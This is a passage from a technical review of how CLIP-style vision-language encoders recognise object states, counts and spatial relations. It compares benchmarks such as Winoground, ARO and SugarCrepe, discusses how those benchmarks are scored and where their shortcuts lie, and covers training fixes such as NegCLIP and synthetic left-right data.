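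The fall to 41% is harder to interpret. With more descriptions of the right object to choose from, CLIP would be less accurate even if it perceived the state equally well. Some distractors also test negation. "Chocolate that is not melted" contains the word "melted", and Kamath and colleagues found that OpenCLIP tends to ignore "not", so an encoder could detect that the chocolate has melted and still give this caption a high score.

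### Cropping the picture to the object

A frame from a cooking video shows hands, bowls and other food, so CLIP might fail because it mixes up the states of different things. Newman and colleagues had people draw boxes around the objects in 1,736 frames, then gave the encoders only what was inside the boxes. CLIP's accuracy on states went from 65.5% to 64.2% with the standard list and from 46.3% to 46.5% with the distractor list. Cropping helped some other encoders (FLAVA gained about 7 points with the distractor list) but did not solve the problem for any of them.

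Cropping does help with a related problem. In computer-drawn scenes with captions such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere", CLIP was right 7% of the time on one set of held-out scenes when given the whole image, and 94% when it processed each object separately. Separating the objects removes confusion about which colour belongs to which shape. Cropping brings no similar improvement for sliced apples and melted chocolate, so CLIP seems to have trouble recognising the state itself.

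Larger encoders did better. On the same 1,736 frames, a large SigLIP model reached 79.1% with the standard list and 57.2% with the distractors.

Newman and colleagues also plotted CLIP's embeddings with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to points in two dimensions. The text embeddings clustered by object, with "whole apple" close to "sliced apple". The image embeddings of raw and cooked bacon did not form separate groups, and cropping a picture moved its point more than cooking the bacon did. These plots are weak evidence that the embeddings lack information about an object's state, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can hide a small but consistent difference that a probe would find.

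### Doors, lights and taps

ChangeIt-Frames covers only irreversible changes, so it leaves out open and closed doors, although many robot tasks consist of opening or closing something. Slicing an apple also changes its whole appearance, while a closed drawer may differ from an open one only along an edge.

Kawaharazuka, Obinata and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Environmental State Recognition with Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models and Black-Box Optimization*, tested mostly reversible states. Their twelve tests included checking whether doors were open, a light or display was on, or water was running from a tap. Most tests used 20 images for tuning and 20 new ones for evaluation, half in each state. For each test, they wrote up to 80 captions, varying the article and the wording, and compared the average scores of the captions for the two states, such as "open" and "closed".

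CLIP averaged 58.7% on the new images, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers used the tuning images to find a weight for each caption, the average rose to 83.1%. The best single pair of captions gave 75.1%.

A companion paper by the same group helps explain the poor result with equal weights. In *Robotic State Recognition with Image-to-Text Retrieval Task of Pre-Trained Vision-Language Model* (2024), they point out that "open door" may score higher than "closed door" whether the door is open or not. The gap between the two scores can still grow when the door opens. They therefore compared the gap with a threshold *C*, chosen from the tuning images, instead of with zero:

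$$u\cdot(v_{\text{open}}-v_{\text{closed}})>C$$

With this threshold and equally weighted captions, CLIP averaged 77% on new images across the twelve tests. For the display, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% in the first study, where the threshold was zero. The captions differed between the studies, so the threshold may not explain the whole gain. Weighting the captions unequally raised the average to 86–91%, depending on how the researchers chose the weights.

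These tests are so small that the 65% to 75% for running water is barely distinguishable from chance: with 20 images, guessing would usually score between 30% and 70%. All the tests also have two clear-cut answers. Kawaharazuka and colleagues leave to future work the stages between closed and open, which include a drawer that a robot has pulled halfway. Finer distinctions are also hard for generative models. In *STATUS Bench*, Ukai and Kurita (2025) found that most openly available ones scored at chance on a strict test of subtle state differences.

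### Pictures that CLIP can hardly tell apart

All the tests so far involve captions, so the text encoder could be at fault. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from the images, looking for pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically although they look clearly different. To avoid inspecting millions of pairs, they used a second encoder, DINOv2, which learns from images alone and tends to retain more visual detail. They searched ImageNet and a web collection for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

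The researchers then examined 150 of these pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine types, including state, quantity and position.

To test contrastive encoders, Tong and colleagues turned some of the questions into short descriptions and added a few new pairs, so that each type had 15. An encoder gets a pair right only if it matches both images with their descriptions. Guessing independently for each image would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives some of the results, with averages over all ten encoders in the study.

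| Encoder | State | Quantity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| SigLIP | 53.3% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| EVA-02, 5 billion parameters | 66.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Average of ten encoders | 53.3% | 22.7% | 18.7% |

Each pair is worth 6.67 points, so *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single values. SigLIP's lead over CLIP on quantity, for example, amounts to three pairs. The averages are steadier, although all ten encoders were tested on the same 15 pairs. These averages suggest that newer and larger encoders have improved on states but not on quantity or position. Tong and colleagues also found that scale helped only with state and colour. Retraining can also help with states, and *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports a gain of 33.3 points, or five pairs.

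CLIP ViT-L/14 scores low partly because the researchers chose most of the pairs based on its confusions. The pairs show that such confusions exist but not how common they are. The researchers did not choose pairs based on the other encoders' errors, so those encoders' results on quantity and position are better evidence of a general weakness.

Two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, and the distance between them is 0.32. A caption whose embedding pointed along the difference between two such image embeddings could give the images scores that differ by as much as 0.32. The embeddings of a CLIP-blind pair are therefore close together but still differ, and captions fail to separate the images if the caption embeddings do not point along that difference.

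There is some evidence that the image encoder also contributes to these errors. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, generative models that combine a CLIP-type image encoder with their own language models, did badly on the same types of question as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7 across the nine types. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports better results on these pairs after training CLIP to organise its image embeddings more like DINOv2's.

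### A direction from two to three

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, provide the main evidence that image embeddings do represent counts and states. They tested whether a change such as two objects becoming three, or a clean object becoming dirty, moves an embedding in a consistent direction. The tests covered ten such changes and 46 image encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP.

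For the change from two to three, they used four kinds of image: dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and computer-drawn shapes. Within one kind, they matched each "two" image with a "three" image so that the embeddings of the pairs were as close as possible overall. This makes it more likely that the images differ mainly in number. They then subtracted one embedding from the other. If Δₖ is the difference for pair *k* and *d*₋ₖ is the average difference of all the other pairs, the consistency of the direction is

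$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_k,d_{-k})$$

A value of 1 would mean that every pair differs in the same direction, and unrelated directions give values near 0. To test whether a direction carries over between kinds of image, Sonthalia and colleagues compared the average difference from one kind, such as fingers, with individual differences from another, such as dots. The table shows how often the result was clearly higher than for random pairs of images.

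| Change | Within one kind of image | From one kind to another |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |

In nearly every encoder, adding one object shifts the image embedding in a consistent direction among pictures of fingers and in another among pictures of dots, but in about half of the cases the two directions are unrelated. The direction for changing a dog to a horse almost always carries over from one kind of picture to another, such as from photographs to sketches.

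These percentages combine all 46 encoders, and CLIP does better than most. In the CLIP model that the paper shows in detail, the direction from two to three carried over between all twelve ordered pairs of image kinds, and the direction from clean to dirty carried over in all but one. But the direction from two to three carried over weakly, with a consistency of 0.08 to 0.29 between kinds of image, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind. A cosine of 0.29 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so the directions are related but far from the same.

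Other work also finds information about object counts in image encoders. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) probed generative models with 10,800 synthetic images. The probes could detect the number of objects from early layers of the image encoder onward, and the differences between models arose mainly later, when the language model produced its answer. Similarly, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports that probes can recover the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's image embeddings, although accuracy falls from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

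### Why a caption can miss the direction

Sonthalia and colleagues tested no captions, and a direction among image embeddings affects the similarity score only if the caption embeddings line up with it. Suppose that embeddings have three coordinates, as follows:

| | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Photograph of two blocks | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| Photograph of three blocks | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| "Two blocks" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |
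| "Three blocks" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |

A probe that reads the second coordinate of the image embeddings can tell the photographs apart perfectly. The captions also have different embeddings, unlike the two sentences in the earlier toy example. But each photograph scores 0.64 with both captions, because the image embeddings encode the number in the second coordinate and the caption embeddings encode it in the third.

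Let *d* be the change in the image embedding when a third block appears, and let *v*₂ and *v*₃ be the embeddings of the captions "two blocks" and "three blocks". The score for "three blocks" then changes by *d* · *v*₃, and its lead over "two blocks" changes by *d* · (*v*₃ − *v*₂). Both changes are zero if the caption embeddings are orthogonal to *d*, even if *d* is consistent across images. Ordinary training does little to align the caption embeddings with *d*, but the counting loss of Paiss and colleagues directly rewards a larger lead for the caption with the correct number.

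The captions may also line up with *d* but give the wrong answer because one of them, perhaps "open door", scores higher whether the door is open or closed. The threshold in the robot experiments corrects for this. Tuning the caption weights goes further and amounts to training a probe that can only use mixtures of captions, because a weighted sum of scores equals the score of one weighted sum of caption embeddings. The tuning's success suggests that CLIP's image embeddings distinguish many open doors from closed ones, even where equally weighted captions fail to separate them.

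OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compared classifying images by caption with classifying them by probes trained on labelled examples, using the same image embeddings. Captions were 10 to 25 points less accurate on most of the 27 datasets and came within 3 points on only five. On average, a caption did about as well as a probe trained on four labelled images per category. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds on this comparison by treating a category's name as a noisy, misaligned estimate of where its images lie in the embedding space.

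To distinguish counts and states, a caption's embedding has to align precisely with those of the matching images. The embedding of "dog" can be somewhat misaligned and still be closer to images of dogs than to images of horses, because the two groups are far apart. But images of two blocks and three blocks on the same table are close together, so even a small misalignment can outweigh the difference between them.

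## The argument that the tests overstate the failure

Critics argue that these tests make encoders look worse than they are. Many items in Winoground, which uses paired photographs and captions with swapped words, are hard for reasons other than word order. An encoder can also get no credit under Winoground's scoring rule even when its scores contain the right information. Other tests make encoders look better than they are, because a program can pass them without the picture.

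### Items that are hard for other reasons

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan and colleagues went through all 400 Winoground items and labelled those that involve something besides composition (how familiar words combine to describe a particular scene). An item can have several labels.

| Label | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The answer takes outside knowledge, such as which animals are cold-blooded |
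| Unusual image | 56 | At least one picture is unrealistic or very odd |
| Unusual text | 50 | A caption is awkward, ungrammatical or misspelled |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | A caption fits both pictures, or doesn't quite fit either |
| Visually difficult | 38 | The deciding detail is small, blurred or in the background |
| Non-compositional | 30 | The captions share words but not meanings, as with the idiom "fishing for compliments" |
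| No label | 171 | |

More than half of the test (229 items) therefore involves something else. On the visually difficult items, CLIP's image and group scores were zero, possibly because the detail is lost at CLIP's input resolution. The ambiguous items are also unfair, because CLIP scores one picture with one caption at a time, and even a perfect judge working that way could fail them.

Diwan and colleagues also had CLIP search all 800 photographs for the one matching each caption. CLIP ranked the right photograph in its top two for 54% of captions. An encoder that ignored word order could still pass this test by ranking both of an item's photographs first, so for nearly half of the captions CLIP had a problem other than ignoring word order.

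But CLIP also did badly on the 171 items without a label. The 30 non-compositional items were the only group on which it beat chance on all three scores. Awkward wording does not seem to be the main cause either. When the researchers added paraphrases of every caption and combined the scores, the group score rose from 9.5% to 9.75%, a gain of one item.

Long captions raise a similar problem. An encoder that judged each of five details correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 59% of the time, even if combining them added no difficulty. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these accumulated errors separately from the effect of combining details. They gave encoders, including SigLIP 2, a caption with several details and a set of wrong versions that each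 changed one detail. They then tested the same changes in short captions with one detail each, and counted a success only if the encoder got every one right.

Combining the details lowered accuracy but accounted for only part of the decline on longer captions. Encoders also got worse at judging relations as the number of relations grew. A robot command with one relation avoids most of these difficulties, but the encoder still has to recognise that relation.

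### A stricter rule than matching needs

The objection to Winoground's scoring rule is more serious. Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the similarity between photograph *i* and caption *j*, so that *s*₁₁ and *s*₂₂ belong to the correct pairings. The text and image scores require

$$\begin{aligned}\text{text:}\quad & s_{11}>s_{12}\ \text{ and }\ s_{22}>s_{21}\\ \text{image:}\quad & s_{11}>s_{21}\ \text{ and }\ s_{22}>s_{12}\end{aligned}$$

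The chance level for each is 25%. The group score requires all four inequalities, which guessing satisfies one time in six.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose asking only whether the correct pairings have the higher total:

$$s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}$$

Guessing passes this test half of the time. In the following example, the encoder fails Winoground's rule but passes theirs:

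| | "Block left of bowl" | "Bowl left of block" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A, block on the left | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Photograph B, bowl on the left | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Both photographs score higher with the second caption, and both captions score higher with photograph A, so the item earns no points. Yet the correct pairings add up to 0.60 and the wrong ones to 0.59. In terms of the embeddings, the new condition is

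$$(u_1-u_2)\cdot(v_1-v_2)>0$$

Anything that raises a caption's score equally with both photographs cancels out, as does anything that raises a photograph's score equally with both captions. The result then depends only on whether the difference between the photographs aligns with the difference between the captions.

The new rule changes the results a great deal. The table includes ColorSwap, a test of colour and word order, and the near-identical image pairs of Tong and colleagues.

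| Test | Encoder | Group score (chance 16.7%) | Joint matching (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 7.3% | 60.0% |
| Winoground | SigLIP B/16 | 10.3% | 67.0% |
| Tong and colleagues' pairs | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 5.2% | 72.6% |
| Tong and colleagues' pairs | SigLIP B/16 | 23.0% | 81.5% |
| ColorSwap | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 12.0% | 77.7% |
| ColorSwap | SigLIP B/16 | 30.3% | 88.0% |

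The higher chance level explains much of each jump, but not all of it. On Winoground, SigLIP goes from 6 points below chance to 17 points above. Guessing on 400 items would usually score between 45% and 55%, and getting all 30 non-compositional items right while guessing the rest would give only about 54%. The encoders' scores therefore contain some information about who is where that the group score does not reflect.

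Zhu and colleagues call the extra inequalities unnecessary, which is true if the task is to sort two photographs and two captions into pairs. But a robot has to rank camera images against one instruction, which is one of the two comparisons in the image score. In the example above, a robot told to put the bowl left of the block would prefer photograph A, which shows the wrong arrangement. Joint matching would correct this only if the robot already had a picture of each arrangement and knew that exactly one of them was right.

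The image score exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it requires success with both captions. If the encoder scores the same photograph higher for both captions, the image score is zero, even though the encoder is right for one of the two instructions. An image score near zero can therefore mean that the robot's preference is no better than chance, rather than always wrong.

### Passing without the picture

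Tests with one photograph and several captions have the opposite weakness, because the true caption can often be identified without the photograph. ARO's swapped and shuffled captions include sentences like "the grass is eating the horse". *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave such captions to two programs that never received the image: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. On ARO's relation test, Vera chose the true caption 61.7% of the time, and the best of 17 CLIP models chose it 53.9% of the time. On shuffled COCO captions, the grammar checker scored 74.3% and the best CLIP model 44.9%. On nine of ten tasks from three benchmarks, one of the two programs beat every CLIP model.

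They built SugarCrepe to remove this shortcut. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible wrong captions, and people discarded any that were true of the picture. The researchers then scored both captions in each example for plausibility and grammar, and dropped examples until the true caption scored higher exactly as often as the wrong one. On the remaining 7,512 examples, both blind programs scored about 50%.

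The CLIP models still did badly when the wrong caption swapped two objects, scoring between 51% and 67%, compared with 99% for people. The largest model scored 62%. Implausible captions therefore did not cause CLIP's difficulty with swaps.

However, the filter worked only against the programs used to build it. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, audited 17 benchmarks and found that two programs closely related to SugarCrepe's grammar checker averaged 68% on SugarCrepe. Their strongest blind model, which was given only the two captions to choose from, scored higher. They had trained it to write captions for images and tuned it on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's true captions.

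The most striking blind results on ARO come from *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used OPT, an ordinary language model, to pick the more probable caption. The table combines these results with the SugarCrepe results of Udandarao and colleagues.

| Test | Chance | CLIP | Blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50% | 59.0% | 84.7% |
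| ARO, attributes | 50% | 62.0% | 79.8% |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 20% | 46.0% | 97.9% |
| SugarCrepe, object replaced | 50% | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| SugarCrepe, relation replaced | 50% | 69.2% | 81.6% |
| SugarCrepe, objects swapped | 50% | 61.4% | 74.4% |
| SugarCrepe, average of seven types | 50% | 72.9% | 82.4% |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model connects the caption with the picture. CLIP's low scores may still be fair. In ARO, the shortcut favours the true caption, so an encoder near 50% has made little use of either the picture or the shortcut.

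The audit weakens some of the evidence that favours CLIP. CLIP's above-chance results on replaced relations and swapped objects could come from a preference for natural-sounding captions. It beats the blind model only when the wrong caption replaces an object or an attribute, and for attributes the lead is small (80.0% to 74.0%).

The counting tests hold up somewhat better. VALSE, another benchmark in the audit, has three of them. On two, CLIP scored about 62% and no blind model exceeded 53%, so the picture evidently helped. On the third, a blind language model scored 68%, higher than CLIP's 57.5%.

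Lin and colleagues also tried to subtract the preference for common captions. Their method uses a generative model, which gives the probability *P*(*t* | *i*) of writing caption *t* for image *i*. They divide this by the caption's probability without a particular image, which they estimate by showing the model random noise:

$$\text{corrected score}(t,i)=\frac{P(t\mid i)}{P(t)}$$

On ARO's shuffled COCO captions, the correction cut the accuracy of BLIP, a model that can write captions, from 99.4% to 32.4%. Almost all of its success had depended on recognising normal English. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, BLIP's accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 85.5%.

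On Winoground, the same correction raised the text score of LLaVA-1.5, another generative model, from 36.3% to 44.3%. Its image score stayed at 37.0% because, when the caption is fixed, the correction divides every photograph's score by the same number and so can't change their ranking. Likewise, in robot goal scoring, a general preference for one caption can skew a comparison between "open" and "closed", but it doesn't affect which camera image scores highest for a fixed instruction.

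### Photographs that differ only in arrangement

The fairest test of arrangement uses two photographs and two captions, with each caption true of a different photograph. A model that ignores the photographs gives each caption the same score with both. It therefore picks the same caption for both, gets one wrong, and earns no point on the text score. For this reason, Udandarao and colleagues recommend matching several images and captions together.

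Winoground has this design, but its two photographs often show quite different scenes. In What'sUp, a set of household photographs by Kamath and colleagues, only the arrangement of the objects changes between photographs. Its captions are also short and ordinary, so few of the difficulties that Diwan and colleagues found in Winoground apply to it.

Zhu and colleagues regrouped these photographs into opposed pairs and applied both scoring rules to CLIP ViT-B/32. Each row of the table covers about 100 pairs, so guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on joint matching.

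| Photographs | Group score | Joint matching |
|---|---|---|
| Object on or under a table or chair | 3.9% | 78.6% |
| Object left or right of a table or chair | 0% | 40.8% |
| One tabletop object left or right of another | 0% | 55.9% |
| One tabletop object in front of or behind another | 0% | 47.1% |

The critics are right about "on" and "under". CLIP's scores contain useful information about the difference, but general biases toward particular captions or photographs hide it. A threshold tuned on example pictures, like the one that helped with open and closed doors, might recover some of that information. For left and right, and for in front and behind, CLIP is at chance even without those biases. Wording such as "in the background" may still help with depth, as it did for OpenCLIP.

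Zhu and colleagues report much higher figures after a further step. The encoder matches the test photographs to captions, trains on its highest-confidence matches, and repeats this up to ten times. Accuracy on objects left or right of a table or chair rose from 40.8% to 95.9%.

This training uses no correct answers, but it changes the encoder's weights using the test pictures, so the results are weak evidence of how a frozen encoder would score. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold separately for each test, partly by which values worked best. The threshold matters because the training strengthens whatever pattern the first confident matches contain. If most of those matches had been wrong, the training could have taught the encoder to reverse left and right.

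## The argument that better training removes the failure

Encoders may confuse "block left of bowl" with "bowl left of block" because the swapped caption is almost never in the training batch. If so, the objective and the captions are at fault, and researchers can change both while keeping the similarity score. Adding swapped captions to the batch has produced large gains on tests of word order. Gains on left and right have been small or absent, except in miniature encoders trained on an artificial world of numbered pixels.

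### Swapped captions in the batch

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried the remedy with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP ViT-B/32 that they fine-tuned (trained further) on COCO photographs with two kinds of hard negative. First, a program swapped two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each caption, so that "a black dog and a white cat" might become "a white dog and a black cat". Second, for each photograph in a batch, they added one of its three nearest neighbours, as measured by CLIP, with that neighbour's caption and swapped caption.

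With *v′*ⱼ for the embedding of the swapped version of caption *j*, the image-to-text half of the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(u_i\cdot v'_j/\tau)}$$

With swapped captions as negatives, an encoder that gives a caption and its swapped version the same score has an image-to-text loss of at least log 2 on that image. The text-to-image half of the loss leaves out the swapped captions because no photograph matches them. The swapped captions therefore train the encoder to choose between captions for one image, but goal scoring compares images for one caption. Only the neighbouring photographs used as negatives train that comparison directly, and two similar COCO photographs usually differ in much more than the position of one object.

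| Test | CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations (chance 50%) | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| ARO, attributes (chance 50%) | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions (chance 20%) | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| ARO, word order in Flickr30k captions (chance 20%) | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| ImageNet | 75% | 74% | 72% |

Fine-tuning on the same photographs without hard negatives made the encoder worse at word order, so the improvement in word order came from the hard negatives. They made the encoder only slightly worse at recognising objects.

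A language model that never received the photographs scored 85% on ARO's relations, so NegCLIP's 81% does not show that it uses the picture to judge the relation. The results for single relations suggest that it often doesn't. Accuracy rose from 52% to 86% on "on" and from 54% to 75% on "in front of", but it fell from 64% to 43% on "under" and from 56% to 29% on "behind". Guessing gives 50%, so an encoder that had learned what "behind" means would not score 29%. NegCLIP probably learned which object people tend to mention first. People say "the woman in front of the tree" more readily than "the tree behind the woman", so a model that favors captions with the woman first will be right on "in front of" and wrong on "behind".

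Left and right, which make up 65% of the relation cases, offer no such preference to learn, and NegCLIP stayed at chance on them.

NegCLIP also scores only slightly higher than CLIP on the What'sUp photographs, in which only the arrangement changes. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 33.2% for NegCLIP and 31.9% for CLIP, where guessing gives 25%. On the two larger sets of position captions, where guessing gives 50%, NegCLIP scored 46% and 47%, about the same as CLIP.

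### Training on parts of captions

Later methods give the encoder more detailed feedback than one swapped sentence. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) starts from a different error, in which adding a plausible but false detail to a true description raises its score. If a photograph shows a dog but no skateboard, "a dog on a skateboard" should score lower than "a dog". Kargi, Uselis and Oh built 1,437 such comparisons and checked them by hand. On the main COCO set, CLIP scored the short true description higher 34.0% of the time, and only 27.8% when the false detail was a relation, while guessing would give 50%.

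The proposed remedy, CS-CLIP, splits each training caption into units, such as "brown horse" or "horse near barn". A language model writes a minimally changed false version of each unit, such as "white horse" or "horse inside barn". A loss then trains the model to score the image higher with the true unit than with the false one, alongside a NegCLIP-style loss on whole captions. At test time, CS-CLIP computes cosine similarity the same way CLIP does.

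| Encoder | False detail of any kind | False relation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 27.8% |
| NegCLIP | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4% | 79.2% |

In 58.2% of cases, CS-CLIP ranked a true longer description first, the short one second and the false one last. Guessing would produce that order one time in six, so the model does not simply rank short descriptions higher.

The gains shrink as tests become less like the training material. When a different language model wrote the false details, CS-CLIP's accuracy on relations fell from 79.2% to 63.4%. Across 16 established tests of how encoders combine words, it averaged 57.8%, the best of the models compared. That was 5.8 points above CLIP, a much smaller gain than the 42 points it gained on half-truths.

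*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (Li, Huang and Tian, 2026) presents MACCO, a method that trains CLIP without hand-made wrong captions. MACCO hides the words for relations and attributes in a caption, and a small added network restores them from the photograph and the remaining words. It also hides the matching parts of the photograph and restores them with the help of the caption. This is meant to force the encoders to represent what the hidden words describe. After training, the added networks are discarded, leaving an ordinary CLIP model with new weights.

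MACCO raised accuracy from 58.7% to 73.1% on ARO's relations, a test that a model can pass without seeing the image, and from 68.8% to 77.1% on SugarCrepe's replaced relations. On Kamath and colleagues' photographic test of position, which does require the image, accuracy rose only from 41.8% to 43.2%, and guessing gives 41.7%.

### Left and right in the same batch

Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, explain why COCO captions teach so little about left and right. Only about one caption in 500 contains either word. NegCLIP creates negative examples by swapping words within a caption, which can only contrast relations the caption mentions, so a batch of 1,024 captions would have about two that could teach the difference. The captions are also inconsistent, since "on the left" may mean the viewer's left or the left of the person in the picture.

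Training larger encoders on more data does not remove the failure. Across four OpenCLIP models, ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.9% to 78.0%, while accuracy at telling left from right stayed between 50.0% and 50.5%.

To supply the missing examples, Hoehing and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 867 nouns, pasted two objects on a background, and made a second image with the objects swapped. For example, one image is captioned "a car to the left of a policeman" and the other "a policeman to the left of a car". Half of the captions used "right" instead, so the encoder could not rely on the first noun being on the left. Both images went into the same batch, so the encoder could tell them apart only by their arrangement. This trains both halves of the loss, including the comparison between images that a goal score needs. Each batch of 512 had 64 of these examples, and ordinary COCO pairs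 filled the rest.

On real photographs from ARO, accuracy rose from 49% to 57% for "left of" and to 56% for "right of". Both results are well outside the range expected from guessing, but the encoder is still wrong more than 40% of the time.

Training changed the text encoder far more than it changed the accuracy. In CLIP, the embeddings of "X to the left of Y" and "X to the right of Y" have an average cosine of 0.989, an angle of about 8 degrees. After training, the average was 0.595, or about 54 degrees. Part of this change is a general spreading out of the embeddings, because the cosine between random nouns also fell, from 0.79 to 0.17. But the two captions' embeddings were no longer nearly identical, so their similarity cannot explain the remaining errors. The image embeddings may not have changed in the matching direction, or what the encoder learned from pasted pictures may not carry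 over well to photographs. Some of ARO's captions are also unanswerable, such as one that puts a wall to the left of a horse, which lowers the best possible score by an unknown amount.

### Small encoders that learn left and right

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) tested whether the contrastive objective can teach left and right at all. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, they trained small transformers from scratch on images and captions simple enough to inspect. Each image is a row of ten pixels, and each object is a numbered pixel. The captions have forms such as "7 is in the image" and "7 is on the left of 12". Each encoder produces one vector, and training uses CLIP's usual loss.

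A typical run used 20 kinds of object. The encoders were trained on all 20 individually but on only 15 in pairs, and the test used pairs of the other five. When training included enough kinds of object, the encoders picked the right caption for these new pairs with high accuracy. Adding more arrangements of the same objects made little difference. In a version with images of 4 by 4 pixels, accuracy on new pairs was 98%.

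The encoders learned this through attention, the operation by which one vector in a transformer collects information from others. In the image encoder, a summary vector assigns a weight to each pixel. Write *e* for the part of a vector that encodes its content, *p* for the part that encodes its position, *c* for the summary vector and *j* for a pixel. Before scaling, and leaving out minor terms, the weight depends on

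$$(e_c+p_c)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^\top=e_cWe_j^\top+e_cWp_j^\top+p_cWe_j^\top+p_cWp_j^\top$$

where *W* is a learned matrix. The term *e*_c*W**p*_jᵀ depends on where the pixel is but not on which object it shows. In one of the encoder's four attention heads (parallel copies of the operation), this term grew steadily from left to right, so the head gave more weight to the object on the right, whatever it was. Other heads favoured the left. The summary vector thus received the two objects through different routes and could record which was where. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the term from a trained encoder, it could still tell which two objects were present, but its accuracy on their order fell to about 50%.

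Adding captions with "right" to the training set made the task harder. A text encoder with one layer then failed to give the top scores to both "X is on the left of Y" and the equivalent "Y is on the right of X", but one with two layers succeeded. CLIP's text encoder is much deeper, so its failure on spatial relations is unlikely to come from having too few layers.

The study shows that a contrastive loss, a single vector per image and a cosine are enough to learn left and right for unfamiliar pairs of objects, but the training conditions were favourable. Every caption of a pair stated the objects' order from the viewer's side. With 15 kinds of object in pairs and ten images of each ordered pair, about one image in five would share a random batch of 50 with an image of the reversed pair. Web captions seldom describe spatial relations, and a batch of web data would hardly ever contain images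 of the same two objects in both orders.

### Captions that leave out the obvious

The central claim of Kamath and colleagues' 2026 study of caption habits is that more web data would not change these proportions, because people would still leave out what seems obvious. Their tests of OpenCLIP models support this, because extra computation slowly improved counting but did not visibly improve position. Translating captions from other languages into English did not help either. An OpenCLIP model trained on such data scored lower than the English-only model on both position (27.4% compared with 30.6%) and counting (23.3% compared with 43.4%).

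People supply the missing facts when asked. Kamath and colleagues had annotators describe the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions: the one used for COCO, the ones used for the training data of the generative models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, and their own, which asked for position, number, negation and time. The table shows how many captions out of 100 contained each kind of fact.

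| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Molmo | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo instructions mention counts and positions, and annotators wrote more about both. Negation and time became common only when the instructions mentioned them. Requiring longer captions mostly produced more of what people already tended to mention. Asking for positions had a modest effect, and no set of instructions got them into more than about a fifth of the captions.

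To see whether such data improves a model, Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its accuracy on CountBench rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of data with only 6.9% counting gave 50.7%, so the extra counting examples account for about 19 more correct answers on the 507 test images. This is weak support for a claim about contrastive encoders, since LLaVA-1.5 writes answers instead of comparing vectors. Paiss and colleagues more than doubled CLIP's accuracy on CountBench with a counting loss, which is better evidence that targeted data can help a contrastive encoder, at least when the loss also penalises wrong numbers.

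The reporting-bias argument is therefore a reason to doubt that more training of the same kind will remove the failure, but training on captions deliberately written to include positions and counts might still work.

### Rejecting harmless rewordings

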